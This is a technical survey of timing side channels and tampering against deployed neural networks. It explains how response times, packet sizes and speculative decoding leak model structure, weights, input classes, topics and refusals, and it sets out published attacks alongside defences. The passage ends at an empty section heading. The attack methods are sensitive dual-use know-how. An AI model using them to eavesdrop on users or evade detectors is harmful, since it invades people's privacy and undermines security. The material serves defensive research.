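# Timing side channels and neuron-level tampering in deployed neural networks

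## How a deployed network answers a request, and what an attacker can observe or change

A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. Side channels first became a concern in cryptography, where they can reveal a secret key even if the cipher is sound. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) lists power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and timing as the traditional sources. Neural networks that serve the public leak information in similar ways. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, groups side-channel attacks on chatbots by whether they exploit variations in generation speed, differences between cached and uncached data, or the length and timing of network packets.

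Tampering is a separate threat to the same systems. A trained network consists of very many stored numbers, and an attacker who can alter a few of them may be able to break the network or change what it does without retraining it or finding a prompt that misleads it.

### Weights, neurons and activations

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, takes in several numbers and outputs one, called its activation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input.

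Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, works through a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is

(0.2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 = 0.87

The slides then apply the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.87 into 0.70. ReLU, another common choice, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it would give 0.87.

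A layer is a group of neurons that work on the same inputs. With each neuron's weights written as one row of a matrix W, the whole layer becomes

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, b the list of biases, f the non-linear function and y the list of activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A large language model has dozens of layers and billions of weights, and it adds an operation called attention, through which each position in a text draws on earlier positions.

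The formula includes no check that W still holds the values that training produced. If the third weight in the example changed from 0.9 to 90, the same inputs would give a sum of 9.78 and an activation of almost exactly 1, which the next layer would use as input.

### From prompt to streamed reply

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a 300-word question. The *Overview* in NVIDIA's guide to measuring language-model speed divides the handling of such a request into submission, queuing, prefill and decode. On submission, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.75 English words, so the question comes to roughly 400 tokens, plus any hidden instructions and earlier conversation the application adds. The request then queues for a free slot on the hardware.

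In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, handling many tokens in parallel. For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the reply.

Decode produces the rest, one token per step. Each step starts from the newest token, reads all the keys and values in the cache, selects the next token and adds one entry per layer to the cache. Prefill is mostly limited by arithmetic, while decode is mostly limited by memory traffic because every step reads all the weights and the growing cache to produce a single token (Gaikwad, 2026, *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*). The time per step is therefore fairly steady, and *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024)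 treats total generation time as proportional to the number of output tokens.

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the size of the KV cache per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number, where the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation and the 2 counts keys and values separately. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB. A prompt of 128K tokens then needs about 40 GiB, the entire memory of the smaller version of NVIDIA's A100 processor. Operators therefore economise by running many users' requests on the same processors, and many also use prefix caching, which reuses the KV cache of an earlier request when a new one begins with the same tokens.

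Most chatbots stream the reply, sending tokens to the user as the model generates them. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length, because the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a constant. McDonald and Bar Or stress that this is not a flaw in the cryptography, since TLS is not designed to hide size or timing. How much an eavesdropper can observe depends on the service. By their estimate, 21 of the 28 models they measured sent about one token per network event, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time. If a service holds the reply back until it is complete, an eavesdropper can time only the reply as a whole.

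Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, break down the time that a user waits for a streamed reply of N tokens as

total time = TTFT + (ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITL_N)

Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the reply. Inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap between one token and the next. If the first token takes 0.4 seconds and 100 more follow at intervals of 0.05 seconds, the full reply takes 0.4 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.4 seconds.

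NVIDIA's *Metrics* counts queuing, prefill and network delay in TTFT, so it reflects the length of the prompt, how busy the server is and whether some of the prefill work was already in a cache. The gaps between tokens reflect how many tokens the model generated and how quickly each one came. NVIDIA also uses "inter-token latency" for the average gap over a reply. This average is enough for comparing servers, but it hides the token-to-token variation that some attacks depend on.

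An outsider's timing measurements are always noisier than the server's own. Gaikwad distinguishes the interval at which a server emits tokens from that at which the client receives them, because network jitter and buffering alter the spacing and several tokens can arrive in one packet. Under heavy load, time spent in the queue may far exceed everything else in TTFT. Experimenters therefore repeat their measurements. For each model it tested, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) compares 50 timings of cached prompts with 50 of uncached prompts.

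### Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability

Security engineers classify attacks by what the victim loses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies an attack that leaks restricted information as a privacy compromise, a term that covers what traditional security calls a loss of confidentiality. Reading a side channel belongs in this class. An attack that makes a system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants is an integrity violation, and altering stored weights usually belongs in that class. A passive eavesdropper does not change the network or its answers, so the operator has no damage to find and can only reduce what leaks. Altering a weight does change the network, and the operator can in principle detect this by comparing the weight with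 the original.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberately slowing a model down, which is an attack on availability, from timing leakage. Both involve variable running time, but slowing the model degrades the service, while timing leakage reveals the service's internal state.

Some attacks can breach both integrity and confidentiality. *BlockJack* (2026) describes a memory fault in the table that records where a server keeps each user's cached keys and values. The attacker alters a number in the table, which may make the server return a reply that reveals something about another user's prompt.

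### Five attacker positions

What an attacker can do depends mainly on where they stand.

| Position | What the attacker can observe | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API customer | Replies to their own requests, with TTFT and inter-token latencies | Their own prompts, and through them part of what a shared cache holds; no weights |
| Network observer | Size, direction and timing of encrypted packets | Nothing |
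| Co-tenant on the same machine | How the victim's activity affects the speed of the attacker's own program | Nothing by permission; bits in nearby memory if the chips are vulnerable |
| Holder of the model file | Every weight, and every activation for any input they choose | Any weight or neuron in that copy |
| Person with physical access | Power use and electromagnetic emissions, as well as timing | The hardware, including what its memory holds |

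An attacker who is an API customer needs only an account. Yan and Zhang assume this attacker can open several accounts, replay prompts, send requests in timed batches and record every gap in the replies, but cannot read other users' prompts or the cached tensors. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), which compares the assumptions behind published cache defences, quotes one that attackers can time their own requests to the millisecond but cannot directly see another customer's time to first token (TTFT). Such an attacker has to guess what a prompt contains. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, the attacker guesses a prompt's opening and tries to determine whether the server has processed it before.

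A network observer might be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi as the victim. This attacker sends nothing to the victim, but may well be a customer of the same application. Zhang and colleagues assume an eavesdropper who knows what task the victim is using the application for and has learned, as a regular customer, how long different kinds of answer take.

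In this literature, "co-tenant" can refer to any customer of the same service, but a person who runs a program on the victim's physical machine is in a much stronger position. The attacker in *BlockJack* has both kinds of access but no administrator rights. The attack also requires memory that is susceptible to Rowhammer, which a shared machine may not have. Rowhammer is a fault in which repeated access to some rows of a memory chip flips bits in nearby rows.

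Anyone can download the model file if a model's weights are public. Editing the copy affects nobody else until other people run it, but reading it is immediately useful to an attacker because the same weights may be running on a server they can reach in some other way. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries. An operator who serves a public model loses much of the protection of the black-box case.

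### Measuring success

Many side-channel attacks end with a classifier, a program that sorts observations into targets and everything else. An eavesdropper might use one to flag encrypted conversations about a particular subject. Recall is the share of targets that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are targets. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the classifier flags.

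A high recall and a low false-positive rate do not guarantee good precision, because precision also depends on how rare the targets are. Take 10,001 conversations of which one is the target, and a classifier with a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. On average it flags 0.2 real targets and 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 innocent conversation, so

precision = 0.2 / (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

Five out of six alarms are false. The same classifier would have a precision of 99.95% on a test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets. It would need a false-positive rate of 0.002% for half of its alarms to be correct when targets are rare.

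Most classifiers give each item a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off in one number, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. Random guessing gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of targets in the data, which is 50% for a balanced set and 0.01% for one target in 10,001. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that share.

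*Whisper Leak* shows how much the two measures can differ. McDonald and Bar Or sent each model 100 questions on their target topic, 100 times each, and 11,716 questions on other subjects, so the mix was nearly even. For GPT-4o mini as hosted by Microsoft, their best classifier reached an AUPRC of 93.4%. When they projected the results to 10,000 background conversations for each one on the target topic, precision at 10% recall was 2.3%. For 17 of the 28 models, however, the projected precision was 100% even at 20% recall.

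A figure of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms at that threshold in the test data, which were limited. A classifier with an actual false-positive rate of 0.01%, as in the example above, would have about a 30% chance of raising no false alarms across 11,716 background conversations. A single perfect score is therefore compatible with a real precision of 17%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but argue that the consistency across models points to a genuine risk.

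When an attack aims at a particular result, such as recovering a word or making a network give a chosen answer, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate should be compared with chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two possible classes but only one time in ten with ten languages. For tampering, the altered network's accuracy on ordinary inputs also matters, because an operator will soon replace a model that fails at everything but may keep using one that fails only when the attacker wants it to.

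## Response times that vary with the input or the network's structure

A network takes longer to answer when it performs more operations. Its response time can therefore reveal something about its design, such as how many layers it has, or about the user's data, if the number of operations depends on the input. Researchers demonstrated most of these leaks between 2018 and 2024, on image classifiers and detectors far smaller than current language models. But the causes, such as a branch in library code or a shortcut for easy inputs, can occur in a model of any size.

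### Depth from total running time

A network computes its layers one after another, so its running time is roughly the sum of the layers' times. Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, used this to estimate how many layers a hidden network had. Their attacker can query the network, has access to the same model of processor, and wants a substitute that performs about as well. The attacker first times networks of known depth on that processor (100 in the paper) and fits a regression that predicts depth from time.

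The relation between depth and response time is loose, because a wide layer takes longer than a narrow one. In their measurements, a standard 16-layer network took 0.60 seconds, while a 19-layer network with slightly fewer parameters took 0.55. Their best regression had a mean squared error of 3.77, or a typical error of about two layers. It did better on the three networks they attacked, estimating 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8 layers for networks with 9, 11 and 13. They rounded every estimate up, which made all three correct. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 layers for the 11-layer network.

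Knowing the target network's depth reduces the number of possible designs. An automated search then trained 50 designs of the estimated depth to imitate the target's predictions and kept the most accurate. The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Layers in the target | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
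| 9 | 88.03% | 86.06% | 1.97 points |
| 11 | 89.26% | 85.65% | 3.61 points |
| 13 | 90.19% | 85.30% | 4.89 points |

The substitutes had different layer widths and filter sizes from the targets. Their similar accuracy is also weak evidence of how much the timing helped, since networks of many depths can reach such scores on CIFAR-10. Duddu and colleagues took their measurements on the machine that ran the neural network. They proposed that a remote attacker could estimate the network delay and subtract it, but they did not test this. When a developer publishes a model's architecture, its depth is already public.

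### Weights and inputs from the timing of arithmetic

On some small devices, timing can reveal the weights themselves. Many microcontrollers have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic and do it in software, in a number of steps that depends on the digits involved. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, exploited this on three types of microcontroller. Their attacker has physical access to the device and records its power consumption, which shows when each multiplication or activation function starts and ends.

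On these chips, ReLU took a different number of processor cycles for positive and negative sums. An attacker who chooses the inputs can therefore set all but one to zero, raise that one in steps, and tell from the timing when the sum changes sign. At that point the weight times the input roughly cancels the bias. One neuron in the paper has a weight of 0.2598 and a bias of −50.9, and its sum changes sign when the input reaches 196, because 0.2598 × 196 ≈ 50.9. The crossing point gives the ratio of bias to weight, and the timing of the multiplications gives the weight's leading digits. The overall scale remains unknown, but it doesn't affect which class gets the highest score.

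Maji and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. They recovered all the floating-point weights with an error below 1%. When the network used fixed-point or binary numbers, they recovered the weights exactly. On one chip, the ATmega328P, they also reconstructed input images. The same floating-point method was hard to apply on the other two chips, where converting a whole number to floating point took nearly or exactly the same time for every value.

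The attack depends on timing individual operations. Maji and colleagues expected it to be hard to apply directly to larger accelerators, because these run many operations in parallel. Their result therefore matters more for wearable and medical devices than for data centres.

### The predicted class from library code

A remote service can also leak through the software library it uses. *Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023) traced one such leak to the max pooling operation in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Max pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by dividing it into small windows and keeping only the largest number in each.

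PyTorch's CPU code went through each window one number at a time, storing a number and its position whenever it was larger than the largest so far. The amount of work therefore depended on the order of the numbers. The code would store a new maximum four times for a window containing 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, but only once for 4, 3, 2 and 1. Photographs of different classes produce different patterns inside the network, and so different average times.

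Shukla and colleagues compared response times for every pair of classes in CIFAR-10. A statistical test separated 42 of the 45 pairs on one processor and 37 on another. When they timed each layer of their network separately, the test separated 43 pairs using the times from one max-pooling layer and 40 using those from the other. With average pooling, which always performs the same additions, it separated fewer than half.

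They then trained a classifier to infer the class from timing, and it was right 99.35% of the time. Each test record combined times for 100 images of the same class, with 500 timings of each image, so this figure is not the chance of identifying one user's photograph from one reply. In a more realistic test, the victim ran 1,000 classifications of one class while other processes kept the processor busy. The classifier's accuracy was 91% with four processes in total and 83% with eight. In this test, the attacker also needed a program on the server, with ordinary user rights, to detect when the victim's process started and stopped.

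The fix made the code do the same work for every number. It always writes both the new number and the current maximum into a small array and uses the result of the comparison to pick one. This added about 1–2 milliseconds per classification and did not change the network's answers. The timing classifier's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Shukla and colleagues reported the flaw to Meta, PyTorch's original developer, which acknowledged it.

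After the fix, timing variation in the max-pooling layers still separated 7 and 14 of the 45 pairs. Shukla and colleagues treat anything below half as equivalent to guessing, but their test was strict enough that chance alone should separate almost none. The pairs still separated could reflect a weaker leak or drift in the measurements. The researchers caution that other operations may still leak, though exploiting them would take more effort.

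Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model reveals about its training data, did not help because the resulting network still ran the same pooling code. The timing classifier reached 99.2% against this network.

### Networks that stop early on easy inputs

Adaptive neural networks vary their running time on purpose, unlike max pooling, where the variation was an accident of programming. An early-exit network has extra classifiers partway through, and if one of them is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. Other designs pass an input through progressively larger models or choose which blocks of layers to skip. Language models can save time in a comparable way with speculative decoding, in which a predictor that needs little compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in parallel.

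Suppose a clinic's network classifies photographs of skin moles and has two exits. The early exit takes 10 milliseconds and the full network takes 25. Of the benign moles, 60% leave at the early exit, but only 15% of the malignant ones do. (All these numbers are invented.) If half the photographs show benign moles, an attacker who measures a 10-millisecond reply can apply Bayes' rule:

P(benign | fast) = (0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 80%

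For a 25-millisecond reply, the calculation for a malignant mole is

P(malignant | slow) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 68%

An attacker who guesses "benign" after a fast reply and "malignant" after a slow one is right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% without timing. Rare targets are again harder to identify. If 2% of the moles are malignant, a slow reply raises the probability of malignancy to only about 4%. Network delay that varies by 1 millisecond would barely affect the attacker, but a variation of 20 milliseconds would often make the two exits hard to tell apart.

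*Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) measures this leak in six adaptive designs. The attacker is a customer of the service who shares a local network with the victim and times the encrypted replies. The attacker also uses labelled images similar to the victim's to learn how long the service takes for each class. The attack requires the service to handle requests one at a time, since batching would mix several users' inputs in one measurement.

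The images came from CIFAR-10, the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, a collection of skin mole images, and FairFace, a set of face photographs that the networks sorted into three age groups. The attacker tried to infer an image's class (for CIFAR-100, its broader category) or whether someone had altered the image to fool the network. Akinsanya and Brennan also clustered similar response times, because some response times reveal much more than others.

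| Network | Images | Guessing | Success over all inputs | Success in the best cluster | Inputs in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (not adaptive) | Skin moles | 50% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Branchy-AlexNet | Skin moles | 50% | 70.4% | 82.6% | 27.3% |
| RANet | Skin moles | 50% | 72.3% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| Shallow-Deep Network | Faces | 33.3% | 43.2% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
| Branchy-AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 16.1% | 22.2% | 28.8% |
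| BlockDrop | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 25.9% | 98.9% | 4.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a 9.89-fold improvement over guessing, comes from a BlockDrop cluster that contained fewer than one in twenty inputs. Over all inputs, the improvement was about 2.6-fold. On the broad categories of CIFAR-100, overall success was between 5% and 7.4%, compared with 5% for guessing. The skin-mole result is more worrying because nearly a quarter of the images fell into RANet's most revealing cluster. In all four early-exit and cascade designs, benign moles tended to finish sooner, apparently because the early classifiers recognized them better. The mole figures are for a test set with equal numbers of benign and malignant moles.

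The attack still worked over the public internet, with the service in South Carolina and the client about 700 miles away in New Jersey. RANet's best cluster gave 86.5% success and held 23.5% of the images. The typical round trip took 13.1 milliseconds and varied little. To reduce noise, the attacker averaged ten timings of each image when building the profile. Akinsanya and Brennan expected a slower or more congested connection to weaken the attack.

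### Using running time to evade an object detector

An attacker can also use timing to change what a network does. Object detectors such as YOLOv3 draw many overlapping boxes around each possible object, then remove the duplicates with a filter called non-maximum suppression. The neural network takes a fixed time for images of a given size, but the filter takes longer when it has more boxes to compare. A confident detection usually produces more boxes, so the running time indicates the detector's confidence even if the service hides it.

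*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the number of boxes around a single object and the filter's running time. Repeating the object many times within one image strengthened the signal. An outside attacker sees only the total time, so Biton and colleagues estimated the neural network's share by timing all-black images, which contain nothing to detect, and subtracted it. The estimate also worked over a remote connection.

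The evasion attack makes small random changes to a picture and favours those that shorten the running time, because a shorter time suggests that the detector is losing confidence. It repeats this until the detector no longer reports the object. On 280 images, the attack needed smaller changes than a version that relied only on whether the detector had found the object. That version was a weak comparison because it had nothing to guide it while the detector still found the object in every altered picture. The experiment shows that timing adds useful information, but not that this attack beats the best attacks that don't use timing.

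Biton and colleagues also used timing to test whether a set of photographs had been in the detector's training data. The filter ran for at least 75 seconds on 6.8% of enlarged training images and on 2.9% of enlarged images from outside the training set. Such a small difference is almost useless for judging one photograph but informative over a large collection.

### Leaks planted during training

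*FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) considers an attacker who helps build the network, unlike the attackers described so far. In federated learning, several organizations train a model together without handing over their private data, and a dishonest participant can influence the result. The attacker in *FedLeaks* uses that influence to create a strong timing leak, then exploits it once the model is in service.

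In the skin-mole example, suppose such a participant raised the early-exit rate for benign moles from 60% to 90% and lowered the rate for malignant ones from 15% to 5%. With equal numbers of each, the probability that a fast reply indicates a benign mole would rise from 80% to about 95%.

Across three datasets and three adaptive designs, the method produced stronger leaks than honest training did. Existing countermeasures had worked against accidental leaks, but they did not adequately protect against these stronger ones, and they substantially reduced the model's accuracy, efficiency or both. An operator who accepts training contributions from outsiders therefore cannot assume that a defence tested on honestly trained models will be enough.

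### The cost of constant response times

The most direct defence is to delay every reply until the slowest path would have finished. In the two-exit example, the average time without padding is

0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 25 ≈ 19.4 milliseconds

because 37.5% of the images leave early. With padding, every reply takes 25 milliseconds, the same as in a network with no early exit, so the user gains nothing from the shortcut. The operator may still save computation if the server merely holds the reply back and works on other requests in the meantime. If the server fills the gap with dummy calculations, that saving disappears as well.

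Padding every response to match the slowest is practical only if the slowest time is tolerable. Biton and colleagues report that YOLOv3's filtering step can take minutes or even hours in the worst case, which rules out constant-time operation in a car or a security camera. They point to more efficient filters and to newer detectors that perform comparably without this step. The operator of an early-exit network can instead change how confident an early classifier must be for the network to stop there. When Akinsanya and Brennan relaxed this threshold in RANet, the attack's success rate in the most revealing cluster fell from 95% to 75% and the network ran faster, but its accuracy on skin moles dropped from 87.0% to 84.1%.

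An attacker can average away random delays, which seem to add less overhead than padding. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, added random delays to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Individual timings then overlapped heavily, with a spread of about 4.5 microseconds, but the averages still differed by more than 2 microseconds. Averaging 2,000 timings reduces the spread to about 0.1 microseconds, and after about that many measurements, their attack clearly identified which function the device was running.

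They instead rewrote the functions so that the processor executes the same sequence of instructions for every input. Sigmoid and tanh share one approximation formula, and ReLU performs an unnecessary calculation so that it takes as long as they do. The code computes all candidate results and selects one without branching.

| Function | Ordinary version | Constant-time version |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 12 cycles | 88 cycles |
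| Sigmoid | about 221 cycles | 88 cycles |
| Tanh | about 403 cycles | 88 cycles |

Running the activation functions in constant time made sigmoid and tanh faster, because the approximation replaced slow library routines, and its largest error was below 0.0001. ReLU became about seven times slower. Adding GELU and Swish raised the time every function takes to 108 cycles. Maji and colleagues had found similarly uneven effects on speed when they replaced floating-point arithmetic with a constant-time format. A group of 25 multiplications and additions took 25% longer on the ATmega328P but about 73% less time on an ARM Cortex-M0+.

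Constant-time code of this sort hides the input but not the network's depth, since a network with more layers still takes longer to run. Duddu and colleagues suggested adding dummy layers to disguise the depth, which would slow down every reply.

A constant duration does not close other side channels. Maji and colleagues could still distinguish positive from negative sums in their constant-time ReLU by measuring power, with little more than 25 recordings. On larger processors, *GATEBLEED* (2025) detects early exits through the power management of an on-chip accelerator, even when the early and full paths take essentially the same time.

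## What reply length and generation speed reveal

A language model generates its reply token by token, so the total time depends on the reply's length. If the server uses speculative decoding, the generation speed also depends on how predictable the text is. A network observer can measure both the time and the speed without decrypting the traffic.

### Estimating the number of tokens

If the tokens after the first arrive at a steady rate, the number of tokens N in a reply is roughly

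N ≈ 1 + (total time − TTFT) / inter-token latency

For the earlier example of a 5.4-second reply, this gives 101 tokens. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well time tracks token count. For four open models on a local machine, the correlation was at least 0.987, where 1 is a perfect straight line. For GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet, it was only 0.37. They suspected that speculative decoding, network congestion and other customers' requests disturbed the relationship.

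An observer can often estimate the length of a streamed reply by counting packets. Timing is more useful when the service sends the whole reply at once, which is the case Zhang and colleagues tested. Their own servers handled one request at a time, so other users' requests did not add noise to the timing measurements.

### The language of a translation

The same sentence needs different numbers of tokens in different languages. A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, usually gives letter sequences that are common in its training text their own tokens. A frequent English word may be a single token, while a word from a language that is rare in that text breaks into many pieces. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that English-centred models can need up to 13 times as many tokens for some languages as for English.

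Their attack on translation services combines two quantities:

token density = output bytes / output tokens

length ratio = output bytes / input bytes

The length ratio varies because languages differ in sentence length and bytes per character. In an invented example, a 100-byte English sentence becomes 120 bytes in both French and Korean, but takes 30 tokens in French and 60 in Korean. The length ratio is 1.2 for both, but the token density is 4 bytes per token for French and 2 for Korean. At 20 milliseconds per token, the French reply takes 0.6 seconds and the Korean one 1.2, so an observer who knows the reply's size can tell the two languages apart by how long the reply takes.

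The attacker first requests 1,000 translations into each language as a customer of the service and records how the two quantities are distributed. The attacker then observes 50 of the victim's requests and picks the language whose distribution matches best. This assumes that the attacker knows the source language and that the victim keeps translating into the same target language.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with the server in Oregon and the client in Ohio. Using time in place of token counts, they identified the target language with an average precision of 83.2% for the model Tower, 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50. Guessing would be right about 8–11% of the time. All three averages were within 1.5 points of those achieved with exact token counts. The attack identified Chinese and Russian every time but often confused the Romance languages, and its precision for Portuguese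 on MBart50 was only 34%. It used fifty requests, which is a lot to collect from one person. With exact token counts, reducing this to a single request lowered the average precision for Tower from 82.5% to 48%.

### The class behind an explanation

Companies also use language models to sort text into categories and explain each decision. Models tend to write longer explanations for some categories than for others. For example, when Gemma2-9B judged whether two arguments took the same side, it wrote more if its answer was "not similar". An attacker who knows the task can submit examples of both categories, find the token count that best separates them, and adjust that threshold for the length of the input.

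Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on 12 two-class tasks, using prompts that included worked examples. When the explanations in these examples were equally long for both classes, the attack on Gemma2-9B succeeded 63–67% of the time. The rate rose to 79% when the examples reinforced the model's own length bias and fell to 55% when they worked against it. An operator can therefore unknowingly worsen the leak through the choice of examples.

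The remote test on GPT-4o reached an average of 74.7% over five days, with examples that reinforced the bias. OpenAI's server speed was a bigger obstacle than the network, because the time per token varied more than twofold while network delay varied by only about 30%. The attacker therefore sent requests every minute from the same city as the victim, measured the current TTFT and time per token, and used these to convert the victim's waiting time into a token count. A weak overall correlation thus does not protect a service if an attacker can track its speed. However, the attacker knew the task and had to choose between only two classes, so the test does not show that an observer can read arbitrary replies.

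### Refusals

Many models refuse in a sentence or two but answer at greater length, so how long a reply takes can reveal a refusal. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Their attacker is a co-tenant who uses a different graphics processor in the same server and never sees the victim's network traffic. The attacker's own memory reads slow down while the victim's model generates text, so the length of the slowdown indicates the length of the reply.

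On a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the attacker separated refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) of 95.5%. On the 14-billion-parameter version, balanced accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. Mistral-7B gave the attacker nothing to detect because it answered prohibited requests at full length. Song and colleagues found that successive replies merged into one when requests were a second or less apart, so the attack does not yet work on a busy server.

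### Hiding the length of a reply

The simplest countermeasure is to ask the model for explanations of a fixed length. Zhang and colleagues asked for 60-word explanations on three particularly leaky tasks. The attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but rose slightly on Gemma2-9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%. For models that ignore the instruction, Zhang and colleagues suggest using examples that counteract the bias.

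A translation service can't choose its reply length in this way. It can delay each reply until a translation into the language with the most tokens would have finished, but this made the average reply 93% slower for Tower and about 13% slower for the other two models. The operator must also pad the text, which increased its size by 67% for Tower and 108% for the others. A tokenizer that treated languages more evenly would address the cause, but replacing an existing model's tokenizer usually means retraining the model from scratch.

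### How speculative decoding changes the speed

Speculative decoding speeds up generation because checking several proposed tokens takes the main model much less time than generating them one by one. Each round works as follows:

1. A cheap predictor, often a much smaller language model, proposes the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all the proposals in one pass.
3. The server keeps the proposals up to the first one the main model rejects, adds one token from the main model and discards the rest.

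Suppose the predictor proposes four tokens per round and each round takes 60 milliseconds. The reply so far reads "Monday,". The predictor proposes "Tuesday", a comma, "Wednesday" and another comma. The main model accepts all four and adds "Thursday", so the round produces five tokens.

Another reply begins "My grandmother's favourite song was". The predictor proposes "a", "slow", "old" and "waltz". The main model accepts "a" but replaces "slow" with "Portuguese", and the server discards the last two words. This round produces only two tokens. If both patterns continue and the server sends one packet per round, the first ten tokens leave as follows:

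| Time | Packet in the easy reply | Packet in the hard reply |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 5 tokens | 2 tokens |
| 120 ms | 5 tokens (10 in total) | 2 tokens |
| 180 ms | – | 2 tokens |
| 240 ms | – | 2 tokens |
| 300 ms | – | 2 tokens (10 in total) |

The easy reply averages 12 milliseconds per token and the hard one 30. The server sends packets at the same interval for both, but the easy reply's packets are larger. If the server instead puts each token in its own packet, an observer sees bursts of five packets for the easy reply and two for the hard one. Real text mixes easy and hard passages, so each reply produces its own sequence of long and short bursts.

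### Recognizing prompts and topics from speed

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed that a network observer can exploit these differences. They first checked whether OpenAI used efficient inference techniques by timing the first 100 tokens of replies to easy and hard requests. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered both at the same speed. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast.

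Carlini and Nasr's basic attack tries to determine which of two known prompts a user sent, one asking for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers. The attacker sends each prompt about 100 times, records the gaps between packets and fits a statistical model to each set. To rule out reply length as a clue, they limited every reply to 150 tokens. The attack was almost always right on the five open implementations of efficient decoding that they tested. Distinguishing two known prompts has little practical value in itself, but it shows that the gaps carry information about content.

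In a more realistic test, the attacker tried to tell whether a conversation was about medicine or programming. After several exchanges, the success rate on the same five systems ranged from 89.5% to 99.8%, and Carlini and Nasr summarize the precision as above 90%. The attacker had only two topics to choose between and had example conversations from the same server.

Results on commercial services were less consistent. On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model Carlini and Nasr tested, timing alone distinguished the two number prompts 94.7% of the time. On Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was only 60%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets no longer matched the gaps between tokens. But each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. Once they used packet size to correct for this, the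 attack was right every time.

On the ChatGPT website, they used packet sizes as well as the gaps between packets, and replaced the simple statistical model with a small neural network. It separated medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. When choosing among ten languages, it identified a reply's language 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o. They used only the first 400 packets of each reply so that its total length would not reveal the language.

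Such fingerprints can go out of date. Over a month, attacks on Claude stayed effective and those on GPT-4 slowly weakened. The attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An attacker would so have to keep collecting new examples.

### Recovering a secret from the prompt

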